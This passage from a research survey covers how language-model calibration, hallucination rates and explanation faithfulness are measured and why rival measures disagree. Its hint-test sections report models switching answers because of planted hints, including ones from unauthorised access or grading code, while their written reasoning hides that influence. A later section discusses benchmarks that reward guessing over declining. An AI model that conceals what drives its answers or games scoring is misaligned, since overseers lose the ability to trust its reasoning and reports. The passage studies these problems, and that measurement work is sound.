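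A simpler check is to compare each system's score with the score it would get if its confidence always equalled its overall accuracy. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses this benchmark. A only matches its benchmark of 0.24. B does slightly worse than it would with a constant 90% (0.098 against 0.09), and C does much better than its benchmark.

The decomposition is easiest to interpret when several confidence signals are for the same answers, because the uncertainty term is then the same for all of them. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. The signals were the confidence the model stated, a confidence estimate from a probe of its internal activity, and how often ten sampled answers agreed.

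| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. It stayed close to the overall accuracy, much as A's does, and had about half the resolution of agreement between samples.

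Lane considers the decomposition less useful for algorithms than for human forecasters, who tend to use round numbers. An algorithm may never give the same confidence twice, and if every answer has its own bin, resolution and uncertainty cancel out. But language models that state their confidence behave more like human forecasters. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six of them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

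### How the bins change the result

Suppose a system states 62% confidence on 50 questions and gets 41 right (82%), then states 68% on another 50 and gets 24 right (48%). With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 60% to 70%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.20. The system is badly calibrated and is more confident on the group it answers less accurately, but neither problem is visible with the wider bins.

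*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that binning can understate the true calibration error but not overstate it, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. That holds when data are unlimited. With a limited number of answers, narrow bins can overstate the error, because accuracy in a small bin will differ from confidence by chance. If each answer had its own bin, a perfectly calibrated system with confidences all very close to 60% would show a gap of about 0.4 for each right answer and 0.6 for each wrong one, giving an ECE of about 0.48.

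*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for the squared version of ECE. For a perfectly calibrated system with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected squared ECE is about the number of bins divided by six times the number of answers. With ten bins and 100 answers, this is 0.017, equivalent to a typical gap of 13 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, even though the true gap is zero. With 10,000 answers, the typical gap shrinks to 1.3 points. The same model can therefore appear better calibrated just because its test set is larger.

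The placement of bins matters as well as their number. Researchers can give bins equal widths or put an equal number of answers in each. Lane reports that the second approach, called equal-mass binning, is less biased. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tried both. With equal widths, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.075 and a decision model called Jev had 0.157. With equal mass, they had 0.156 and 0.154, so Sonnet 5's lead disappeared. The paper attributes part of the language models' apparent advantage to the fact that they state confidence in a few round numbers, whereas Jev's confidence varies almost continuously. Opus 5, another language model, had a lower ECE than Jev under every binning.

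Other papers have changed the bins and found that their conclusions held. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the ECE of a model's original confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 under five binning rules, but under every rule two correction methods improved on the original and ranked in the same order. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that the ranking of correction methods for image models was stable when the number of bins varied from 20 to 50. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that models were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English with either 5 or 25 bins. These papers compare results within one model, or results that are far apart. A small difference in ECE between two models that express confidence in different ways deserves more suspicion.

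### Why ECE is hard to estimate, and newer methods

The true calibration error depends on how often a system is right at each exact level of confidence. If its confidence varies continuously, a test set may contain only one answer at 71.3%, which is too few to estimate how often the system is right at that level. Researchers therefore have to assume that the system behaves similarly at 71.2% and 71.4%. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that every method needs some such assumption. Without one, for any estimator there are cases where the average error stays large, however many answers researchers collect.

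Recent methods try to make better use of neighbouring answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies ECE-sweep to language models. This method increases the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* uses SmoothECE, which replaces bins with smoothing so that a tiny change in confidence cannot move an answer into another bin. None of these methods should change the conclusion about A, whose true calibration error is zero.

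Chatterjee and Barber's method, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each pair of neighbouring differences, and averages the products. If a system is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel on average. If it is overconfident in some range, neighbouring differences there tend to both be negative, so their products are positive on average. B's differences average −0.09, so the products average 0.0081, the square of its calibration gap. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, but it can be lower when a system's accuracy changes rapidly with confidence.

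They tested it on four classifiers that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Its estimates were closer than the binned ones to a reference value calculated from 50,000 reviews. Using ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers and poorly for the others, and increasing the number of bins in proportion to the sample size gave estimates that were consistently too high. The reference value was itself a binned estimate, corrected for bias, but simulations in which the true error was known gave similar results.

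*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) treats measuring calibration error as a prediction problem. It uses four-fifths of the answers to learn a correction to the stated confidence, then tests the correction's direction on the remaining fifth, and repeats this with a different fifth until every answer has been used for testing. For B, the correction would be downwards, so the estimate is the average of confidence minus outcome on the test answers, which is 0.09. The estimate falls if the correction points the wrong way for some answers, so V-ECE tends to understate calibration error, whereas ordinary ECE tends to overstate it.

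To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers, fitted a model of how often each was right at each confidence level, and drew new outcomes from that model. Most estimators that used the same answers for both fitting and measurement overstated the absolute error, which ECE targets, in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. For classifiers with three or more classes, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate of five estimators.

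For two classes the advantage is smaller. A variant of V-ECE was the most accurate of 16 estimators of the absolute error, but the default version did no better than ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. This two-class result is the most relevant to language models' confidence in their answers, because an answer is either right or wrong. However, the classifiers in the test used tabular data, and many were already well calibrated. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each dataset by absolute error, the older kind of estimator, which is fitted to the answers it measures, recovered the true order better than V-ECE did.

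## How factuality and explanation faithfulness are calculated, and what theory says about them

All the calibration measures above assume that someone has already marked each answer right or wrong. Measuring factuality consists mostly of doing this marking, and the result depends on how researchers treat long texts and refusals to answer. Explanation faithfulness is harder to measure because researchers have no answer key for what led a model to its output.

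### Short answers and long texts

In the simplest factuality tests, such as SimpleQA and TriviaQA, researchers ask a model questions with short answers, like a name or a date. A grader compares each answer with a key, and the score is the share that are right. The grader is often another language model, since an exact text comparison would reject "Marie Skłodowska Curie" if the key had "Marie Curie".

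For longer texts, researchers split the text into separate claims and check each one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods, HalluMeasure and CLATTER. In CLATTER, a language model splits the text into claims, finds the evidence relevant to each claim, decides whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts.

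A text's factuality score depends heavily on how the verdicts on its claims are combined. Suppose a model writes texts of 50 claims about a drug, and each claim has a 98% chance of being true. The average score per claim is 98%, but if the errors are independent, only 36% of the texts contain no errors. Padding can also raise an average. A text with 5 false claims out of 25 scores 80%, and adding 25 trivially true claims raises the score to 90% without correcting anything.

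The evidence a checker uses also affects what it measures. A checker that compares the claims with a document the model was given measures source faithfulness. If a patient's notes wrongly list an allergy to penicillin, a summary that repeats the error is faithful to its source but not factual.

### Scoring that allows the model to decline

Two more invented systems, G and D, answer 100 questions. G always guesses when it is unsure, and D often declines.

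| | System G | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 10% |
| Right when it answered | 70% | 91% |
| Right minus wrong | 40 | 45 |

G scores better on accuracy and D on everything else. The hallucination rate here is the number of questions the system got wrong divided by the number it either got wrong or declined to answer. For D, that is 5 out of 50. G never declines, so its rate is 100%, and it would still be 100% if G got 99 questions right and one wrong.

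The rate can also rise when a system improves. If D's developer taught it the answers to 40 of the 45 questions it declined, it would get 90 right and 5 wrong and decline 5. It would still make 5 errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 10% to 50%.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses this definition in its AA-Omniscience test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports the first results, with rates of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5.

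These figures measure how often each model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly, but not how often it answers correctly. In a later set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 43, one point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 must therefore have been wrong on about 24% of the questions, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%.

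A model with a low hallucination rate can still be wrong more often than right when it answers. In the first results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but an accuracy of only 16%, and it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. Leaving aside partly correct answers, it was right on about 42% of the questions it attempted. Grok 4, with an accuracy of 39%, was right on about 50% of the questions it attempted, so its answers were more likely to be correct even though its hallucination rate was more than twice as high.

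Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, and counts both in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current test has 3,000 questions, and accuracy makes up 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. With those weights, G would score 7 points out of 15 and D would score 9.5. A system that declined every question would score 5, the same as one that answered half correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest.

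### Why calibrated models produce some false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked whether a language model would still make false statements if it had learned from text that contained none. They proved that it would, under certain conditions, if the facts are arbitrary ones that no rule can predict. Their example is who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. The proof makes four assumptions:

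- The training documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, and they contain no errors.
- Each document states at most one such fact, and the model writes without a prompt.
- Possible false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- Among statements that are missing from the training data, none is much more likely than the others to be true or to appear in future text. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

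The argument relies on the share of the training data made up of facts that appear exactly once. This share is a good estimate of the chance that the next document from the same source will state a fact that isn't in the training data, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the lunch statements appear only once, about 20% of future lunch statements will be new.

A model that only repeated its training data would assign zero probability to new statements, which make up 20% of real text, so it would not be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. A calibrated model has to produce new statements at least about 20% of the time. Nearly all of them will be false, because the model can't distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones.

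With a probability of at least 99%, the share of false statements is no lower than

once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. Take a perfectly calibrated model, a million documents, a once-seen share of 20%, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The minimum is 0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

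The minimum depends heavily on the assumptions. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone is 0.82 and the formula guarantees nothing in most cases. The minimum also depends on regularity, which requires unseen statements to be about equally likely to be true and to have about the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of the proof, finds that without the second condition, the correction grows with the number of training documents, and the guarantee disappears once there are more documents than unseen statements per fact. This would already have happened in the lunch example.

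Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. The titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so the theorem doesn't explain why language models have produced so many nonexistent references, though limits on a model's capacity might.

### What "calibrated" means in these proofs

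Calibration in these proofs concerns the distribution of the text a model generates, whereas ECE and the Brier score usually assess the confidence a model states. A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if, at every probability level, the statements it generates with that probability appear in real text with the same probability on average. For example, the statements it generates with a probability of one in a billion must have an average probability of one in a billion in real text.

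A model could meet this standard while claiming 99% confidence in every answer, or fall far short of it even though its stated confidence has an ECE of 0. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect that training a model to state its confidence accurately would make it hallucinate more.

The two kinds of calibration are easy to confuse, partly because Kalai and Vempala illustrate their argument with a chart of GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice test. They acknowledge that this isn't the kind of calibration in their theorem. In the chart, GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and less so afterwards.

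Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". They compared generating text with an easier task, which is to sort an even mixture of valid statements and random errors into the two groups. Any language model can do this by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's rate of generating errors is at least

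2 × (its error rate in sorting) − (number of valid responses / number of erroneous ones) − δ.

The last term, δ, is their measure of miscalibration, the difference between the share of generated text and the share of real text that lies above the probability threshold. If a model misclassifies 10% of the mixture and the other two terms are small, at least about 20% of what it generates will be errors.

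Kalai and colleagues point out that this is a weaker condition than a low ECE, because it involves only one threshold. They also explain why δ should be small in a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would bring the model closer to its training data, and training should already have made such a simple correction.

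For arbitrary facts, the new theorem holds even when there are few possible wrong answers. Suppose a model learns from 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of which concern a person whose birthday appears only once. If δ is zero, the model's error rate is at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be about 20%, so the minimum can't be much higher.

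None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would fail the calibration condition, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than people do in real text. Later training can likewise move a language model away from the distribution of its training text, and developers often want this change.

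The formulas are also poor predictors of how often a particular model will hallucinate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, considered using them to estimate exactly how much once-seen facts and miscalibration contribute. They found that the estimates varied considerably with model type, model size and data, and studied only the general relationship. The miscalibration term can't be calculated directly for real text, because nobody knows the true distribution.

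### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, declining can never be the best choice. For example, if a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a date earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. The proof assumes only that the model's answers are chosen to maximise its expected score under a known scoring rule, and that the model assigns some answer a nonzero probability of being right.

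Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. In several of the ten, a language model grades the answers and may sometimes mark a convincing wrong answer as correct. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly said it created AA-Omniscience because tests that don't penalize wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question.

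As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability c of being right has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula), and 9 at 90%.

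| Threshold | Penalty | System G | System D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 45 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 5 |

G scores higher only when the penalty is below 0.8. But the table assumes that both systems give the same answers at every threshold, whereas a test states the threshold so that systems can adapt to it. A model that could accurately estimate how likely each of its answers was to be right could do well at every threshold by declining to answer more often as the penalty rose. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it is much closer to ordinary calibration than the calibration in their theorem about base models is. They point out that if the test doesn't state the penalty, no single model will be best for every penalty unless it is always right.

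The proof shows that guessing raises a model's expected score when only accuracy counts, but not that this is the main reason models guess. Showing that would require evidence about how developers train models. All developers face the same well-known benchmarks, most of which reward guessing, but in the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed on 26% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and Grok 4 on 64%. Something other than the shared scoring rule must explain a difference that large.

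### Measuring the faithfulness of an explanation

Wang and colleagues report that many researchers confuse explanation faithfulness with source faithfulness, and cite an earlier survey of hallucination that uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the user's input. In the hospital example, the model could quote the patient's note perfectly and still give a reason that played no part in its decision.

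Source faithfulness is easier to check, because the source is available for comparison. Researchers usually check an explanation by changing the input and observing how the model responds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses measures for two kinds of explanation. An attribution assigns an importance score to every feature of the input, such as each word. A rationale picks out some of the features as the reason for the output.

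Infidelity measures how far an attribution's predictions are from the actual effects of changing the input, so lower is better. Researchers make random changes to the input, use the attribution's importance numbers to predict how far each change will lower the model's score for its original output, and average the squared differences between the predicted and actual drops. Suppose an attribution gives the word "ambulance" an importance of 0.30 and "fever" 0.10. If removing "ambulance" lowers the score by 0.20 and removing "fever" lowers it by 0.10, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0, so infidelity is 0.005.

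Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are measures for rationales:

- Sufficiency is the full score minus the score when the model sees only the rationale. A low value means that the rationale is nearly enough to produce the output, so lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the full score minus the score when the rationale is missing from the input. A high value means that the output depends on the rationale, so higher is better.

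Imagine that the triage model gives a patient a score of 0.9 for the most urgent level, and that two explanations offer different reasons.

| | Score with the reason alone | Score without the reason | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason 1 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Reason 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Reason 1 scores better on sufficiency, and reason 2 scores better on comprehensiveness. This could happen if the note contained two separate grounds for urgency: chest pain with sweating, and low blood pressure with a fast pulse. Reason 1 might be chest pain and sweating, which are almost enough by themselves, but which the model can do without because the other pair remains. Reason 2 might be sweating and low blood pressure. Removing these weakens both grounds, but they don't make up either ground in full. Both scores are correct,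 because sufficiency measures how close a reason comes to being enough for the output, while comprehensiveness measures how much the output depends on it.

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give formulas for six of the many measures of faithfulness. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in an attribution in turn as the rationale and average the five results. Another measure is the smallest share of words that must be removed, in order of importance, to change the model's decision. For one film review, this measure ranked an explanation first out of four, while sufficiency ranked it last.

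All these measures share a practical problem. A note with half its words missing looks unlike anything the model saw in training, so its score may fall even if the missing words had little effect on the original decision.

### Whether the measures should agree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that any such measure combines three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to aggregate those assessments into one number. They rebuilt eight existing measures from these components and required each reconstruction to rank explanations exactly as the original did. The table describes four of the measures, with every assessment arranged so that higher is better.

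| Measure | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input with random changes | Minus the squared error in the predicted drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input with random sets of features replaced | Actual drop, paired with the total importance of the replaced features | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Drop in score | Average (of one comparison) |
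| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Score for the rationale minus the full score | Average (of one comparison) |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ both in the input the model receives and in whether a fall in its score counts for or against the explanation. Writing the measures this way also lets us test whether they can conflict without measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues built a small model with four features and a full score of 20, and compared three attributions. For the two rationale measures, they used each attribution's two most important features.

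| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three measures has a different winner. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. Every number in the table is exact, so more data or more careful measurement would not make the measures agree.

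Shanklin and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should expect to need several measures. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and most don't. A list of words might mean that the output depends on those words, that they are enough to produce it, or that they matter more than the others. The right measure depends on which claim the explanation's users need to be true. Shanklin and colleagues apply this reasoning to the notices that American lenders send when they refuse credit.

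Others have drawn harsher conclusions. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who judged some of the measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and cite Azzolin and colleagues, who questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal at all for graph neural networks, which process data about connected items. On this view, if a developer can make an explanation pass or fail by changing the measure, the developer learns nothing about the explanation from the result.

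The four-feature example answers well the part of this objection that rests on disagreement alone, since correct measurements of different claims can disagree. But it doesn't show that the disagreements researchers find in practice are of this kind. If two measures that test the same claim give different results, or if one measure's result depends on whether the researcher deletes words or replaces them with blanks, the charge of unreliability still stands. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether a choice like the replacement value is part of the claim or part of the measurement.

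Their evidence that the eight measures share one underlying idea of faithfulness is also weaker than it looks, because their framework includes only measures that assess an explanation by the model's scores on different inputs. Any measures it includes would therefore share that standard. The framework excludes tests that retrain the model, and someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject the standard.

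### The hint test for written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Users may read it as an explanation of the answer, but a model can produce a convincing argument for an answer it reached in some other way. The hint test checks for this by introducing an influence that the researcher knows about:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
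2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Select the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning on those questions admits that the hint had an influence.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ran the test on two models using GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They kept only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and had four other language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

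Like the hallucination rate, this percentage doesn't measure how often the problem arises. Suppose a hint changes one model's answers to 50 out of 200 questions, and the model's explanations mention the hint's influence in 40 of those cases. The same hint changes 4 of another model's answers, and one explanation mentions its influence. The first model scores 80% and the second 25%, but the first model's explanations omit the hint's influence on 10 questions and the second's on 3. The second score is also based on only four cases.

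Some answers would have changed to the hinted one by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently when it sees it again. In those cases, there is no reason for the model's reasoning to mention the hint. Researchers can estimate how often these chance changes happen by repeating the question without a hint.

Studies also differ in what they count as a failure. According to Wang et al., Turpin et al. measured how far a misleading hint lowered the model's accuracy, while later studies checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. A model that always followed the hint and said so would do badly on the first measure and perfectly on the second, because the first measures robustness to misleading suggestions and only the second measures explanation faithfulness.

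Other tests change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using the reasoning. But a capable model may also notice and correct the mistake, or answer an easy question without any reasoning. It can therefore look less faithful because it is better at the task.

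Jia and colleagues wanted measures that don't need a specially designed hint, so they proposed three properties of faithful reasoning. The reasoning should be sufficient (a reader can predict the answer from it), complete (the prompt gives that reader no further information about the answer) and necessary (changing the reasoning would change the answer). "Sufficient" here describes the written reasoning, whereas the earlier measure of sufficiency tests a selected part of the input.

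They present a concealed hint as a typical failure of completeness, but their formula doesn't always detect one. If the reasoning fully determines the answer, the prompt adds no further information about it, so the reasoning counts as complete. A model that follows the professor's hint and then invents a thorough scientific argument for A would satisfy both sufficiency and completeness but fail the hint test.

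## Rival measures applied to the same outputs

Two studies that score the same property usually differ in their models, questions and prompts as well as their measures, so a gap between their results is hard to interpret. Some researchers avoid this problem by scoring one set of outputs in several ways. Any gap must then come from the measures, and the pattern of disagreements often helps show whether the measures capture different properties, define one property differently or contain error.

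### Written reasoning

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied the hint test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. With 498 multiple-choice questions and hints towards wrong answers, this produced 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint:

- A word search looked for 38 patterns, such as a phrase about what the professor suggested. It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
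- A pipeline ran the same search, then passed every case without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It found an acknowledgement in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It found this in 69.7%.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet 4 varied greatly with the kind of hint.

| Source of the hinted answer | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
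|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's suggestion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Code for grading the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Young traces the gap to two definitions of acknowledgement. Suppose the tested model writes in its reasoning that a professor suggested B, works through some chemistry, and concludes that the answer is also B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement because the reasoning mentions the hint. Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the tested model gives the chemistry as its basis for the answer.

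Both definitions are useful. Someone monitoring a model for outside influence may need only a mention of it, since that is enough to prompt a closer look. But the model in this example gave a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim of independent analysis is probably false. Sonnet 4's criterion is therefore closer to explanation faithfulness.

For hints in the form of a suggestion, the pipeline accepted all but two of the 1,097 cases that Sonnet 4 accepted, along with 883 that Sonnet 4 rejected. This closely matches what we would expect if one definition were a stricter version of the other. The kappa of 0.06 is near the maximum possible given how often each classifier accepted a case, about 0.064, so its low value doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

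A stricter definition explains the results for the other hints less well. A model can hardly present a hint as its reason without mentioning it, so a stricter definition can't explain the 722 cases that only Sonnet 4 accepted, about a quarter of all its disagreements with the word search. In one of Young's examples, the reasoning refers to the "expected format" of the answer. The word search found no term associated with the attached data, whereas Sonnet 4 took the phrase as an indirect reference to the data. Either the word search missed a mention or Sonnet 4 read too much into a vague phrase.

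Classifiers with similar overall rates can also disagree on many individual cases. For hints in grading code, the rates differed by only 2.9 points, but the classifiers disagreed on 543 cases, or 19%. The pipeline alone accepted 313 of these and Sonnet 4 alone accepted 230, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the overall rates.

Young attributes the gap to the definitions, not to measurement error. That seems right for suggestions, but both probably contribute for the other hints. The pipeline and the Sonnet 4 classifier also use different language models, so their definitions are not the only difference between them. The effect of the definition would be much clearer if Sonnet 4 had judged every case twice, once for mention and once for dependence.

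The choice of classifier also changes which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Even so, the two rankings correlate at 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90), and without Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B the correlation would be about 0.93. QwQ-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash take the last two places under both classifiers. The choice of classifier therefore matters more to a developer looking for the most faithful model than to one trying to avoid the least faithful.

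Young recommends that researchers report a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single figure. Running a second classifier is cheap, since Sonnet 4 judged all the cases for $48.99. But a range implies a single true figure between its ends. If one classifier measures mention and the other measures dependence, there are two true figures, and reporting each under its own name would be more informative.

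The choice of classifier matters most when readers compare separate studies. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young reported 94.8% using a classification pipeline and 74.8% using Sonnet 4 as the classifier. Only the 20-point difference between Young's two figures can be attributed to the classifier, because Chen and colleagues used different prompts and a different version of the model.

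### Other kinds of explanation

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared two metrics for the explanations that language models write to justify an answer. The first averages three scores:

- whether the explanation contains the answers to questions that the model wrote from it
- whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support another one
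- whether the model recognises that it lacks information when important words are missing

The second metric uses only a version of the rewriting test. The model edits the explanation as little as possible to support a particular alternative, and the explanation counts as faithful if the model then switches to that alternative.

The two metrics gave opposite results for an average of 50.4% of explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. The rate ranged from 36% to 67% across 24 combinations of model and dataset. This much disagreement is surprising because both metrics use the same rewriting test.

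One reason is that the first metric includes properties other than faithfulness. A model could invent a detailed explanation unrelated to its answer, and the explanation would still contain the answers to questions written from it. That score measures whether an explanation is informative, which is separate from whether it is faithful.

Another reason the metrics disagree is the cut-off. The first metric gives a score between 0 and 1, and Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset, which was meant to select the top quarter. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 477 of 1,000 explanations passed the first metric and failed the second, so well over a quarter passed the first. Presumably many explanations tied at the cut-off. A different cut-off would have produced a different rate of disagreement from the same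 explanations.

Which metric passed more explanations also depended on the dataset. On GSM8K, just 40 explanations passed only the second metric, but on a dataset about causal judgement, 279 passed only the second and 127 only the first. Making either metric stricter or more lenient by a fixed amount would not remove both gaps.

Dhaini and colleagues also used the metrics to choose which explained examples to put in a model's prompt. On GSM8K, choosing the explanations that scored best on the first metric raised average accuracy by 7.3 points over random choice, while choosing by the second lowered it by 0.3 points. For one model, Mistral-7B, the second metric's choices cut accuracy by 40.5 points and the first metric's by 5.7. The choice of metric therefore matters when filtering examples, but these results don't show that the first metric measures faithfulness better, because an explanation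 can help a model solve a problem without describing how any model reached its answer.

Attributions give each input feature an importance score, and metrics for them sometimes agree much better. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods for explaining models that process documents such as forms and receipts, and compared how nine faithfulness metrics ranked the methods. Five of the metrics correlated strongly with one another. A sixth correlated with other faithfulness metrics at around 0.5 to 0.65, and a seventh correlated only weakly with one of them. The last two, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest.

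Those two metrics failed because their raw scores differed too little between explanation methods to rank them. Monotonicity gives 1 if the model's score moves steadily in one direction as features change in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. A little noise is enough to break the pattern, so most results were 0. Infidelity gave nearly the same value to every explanation method except the two based on the model's attention weights.

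Infidelity also disagreed with other measures in the four-feature example by Shanklin and colleagues, but there every number was exact and the measures tested different claims. In the document models, infidelity had stopped distinguishing between explanations. The correlations would look much the same in both cases, so researchers need to inspect the scores themselves before concluding that two metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness.

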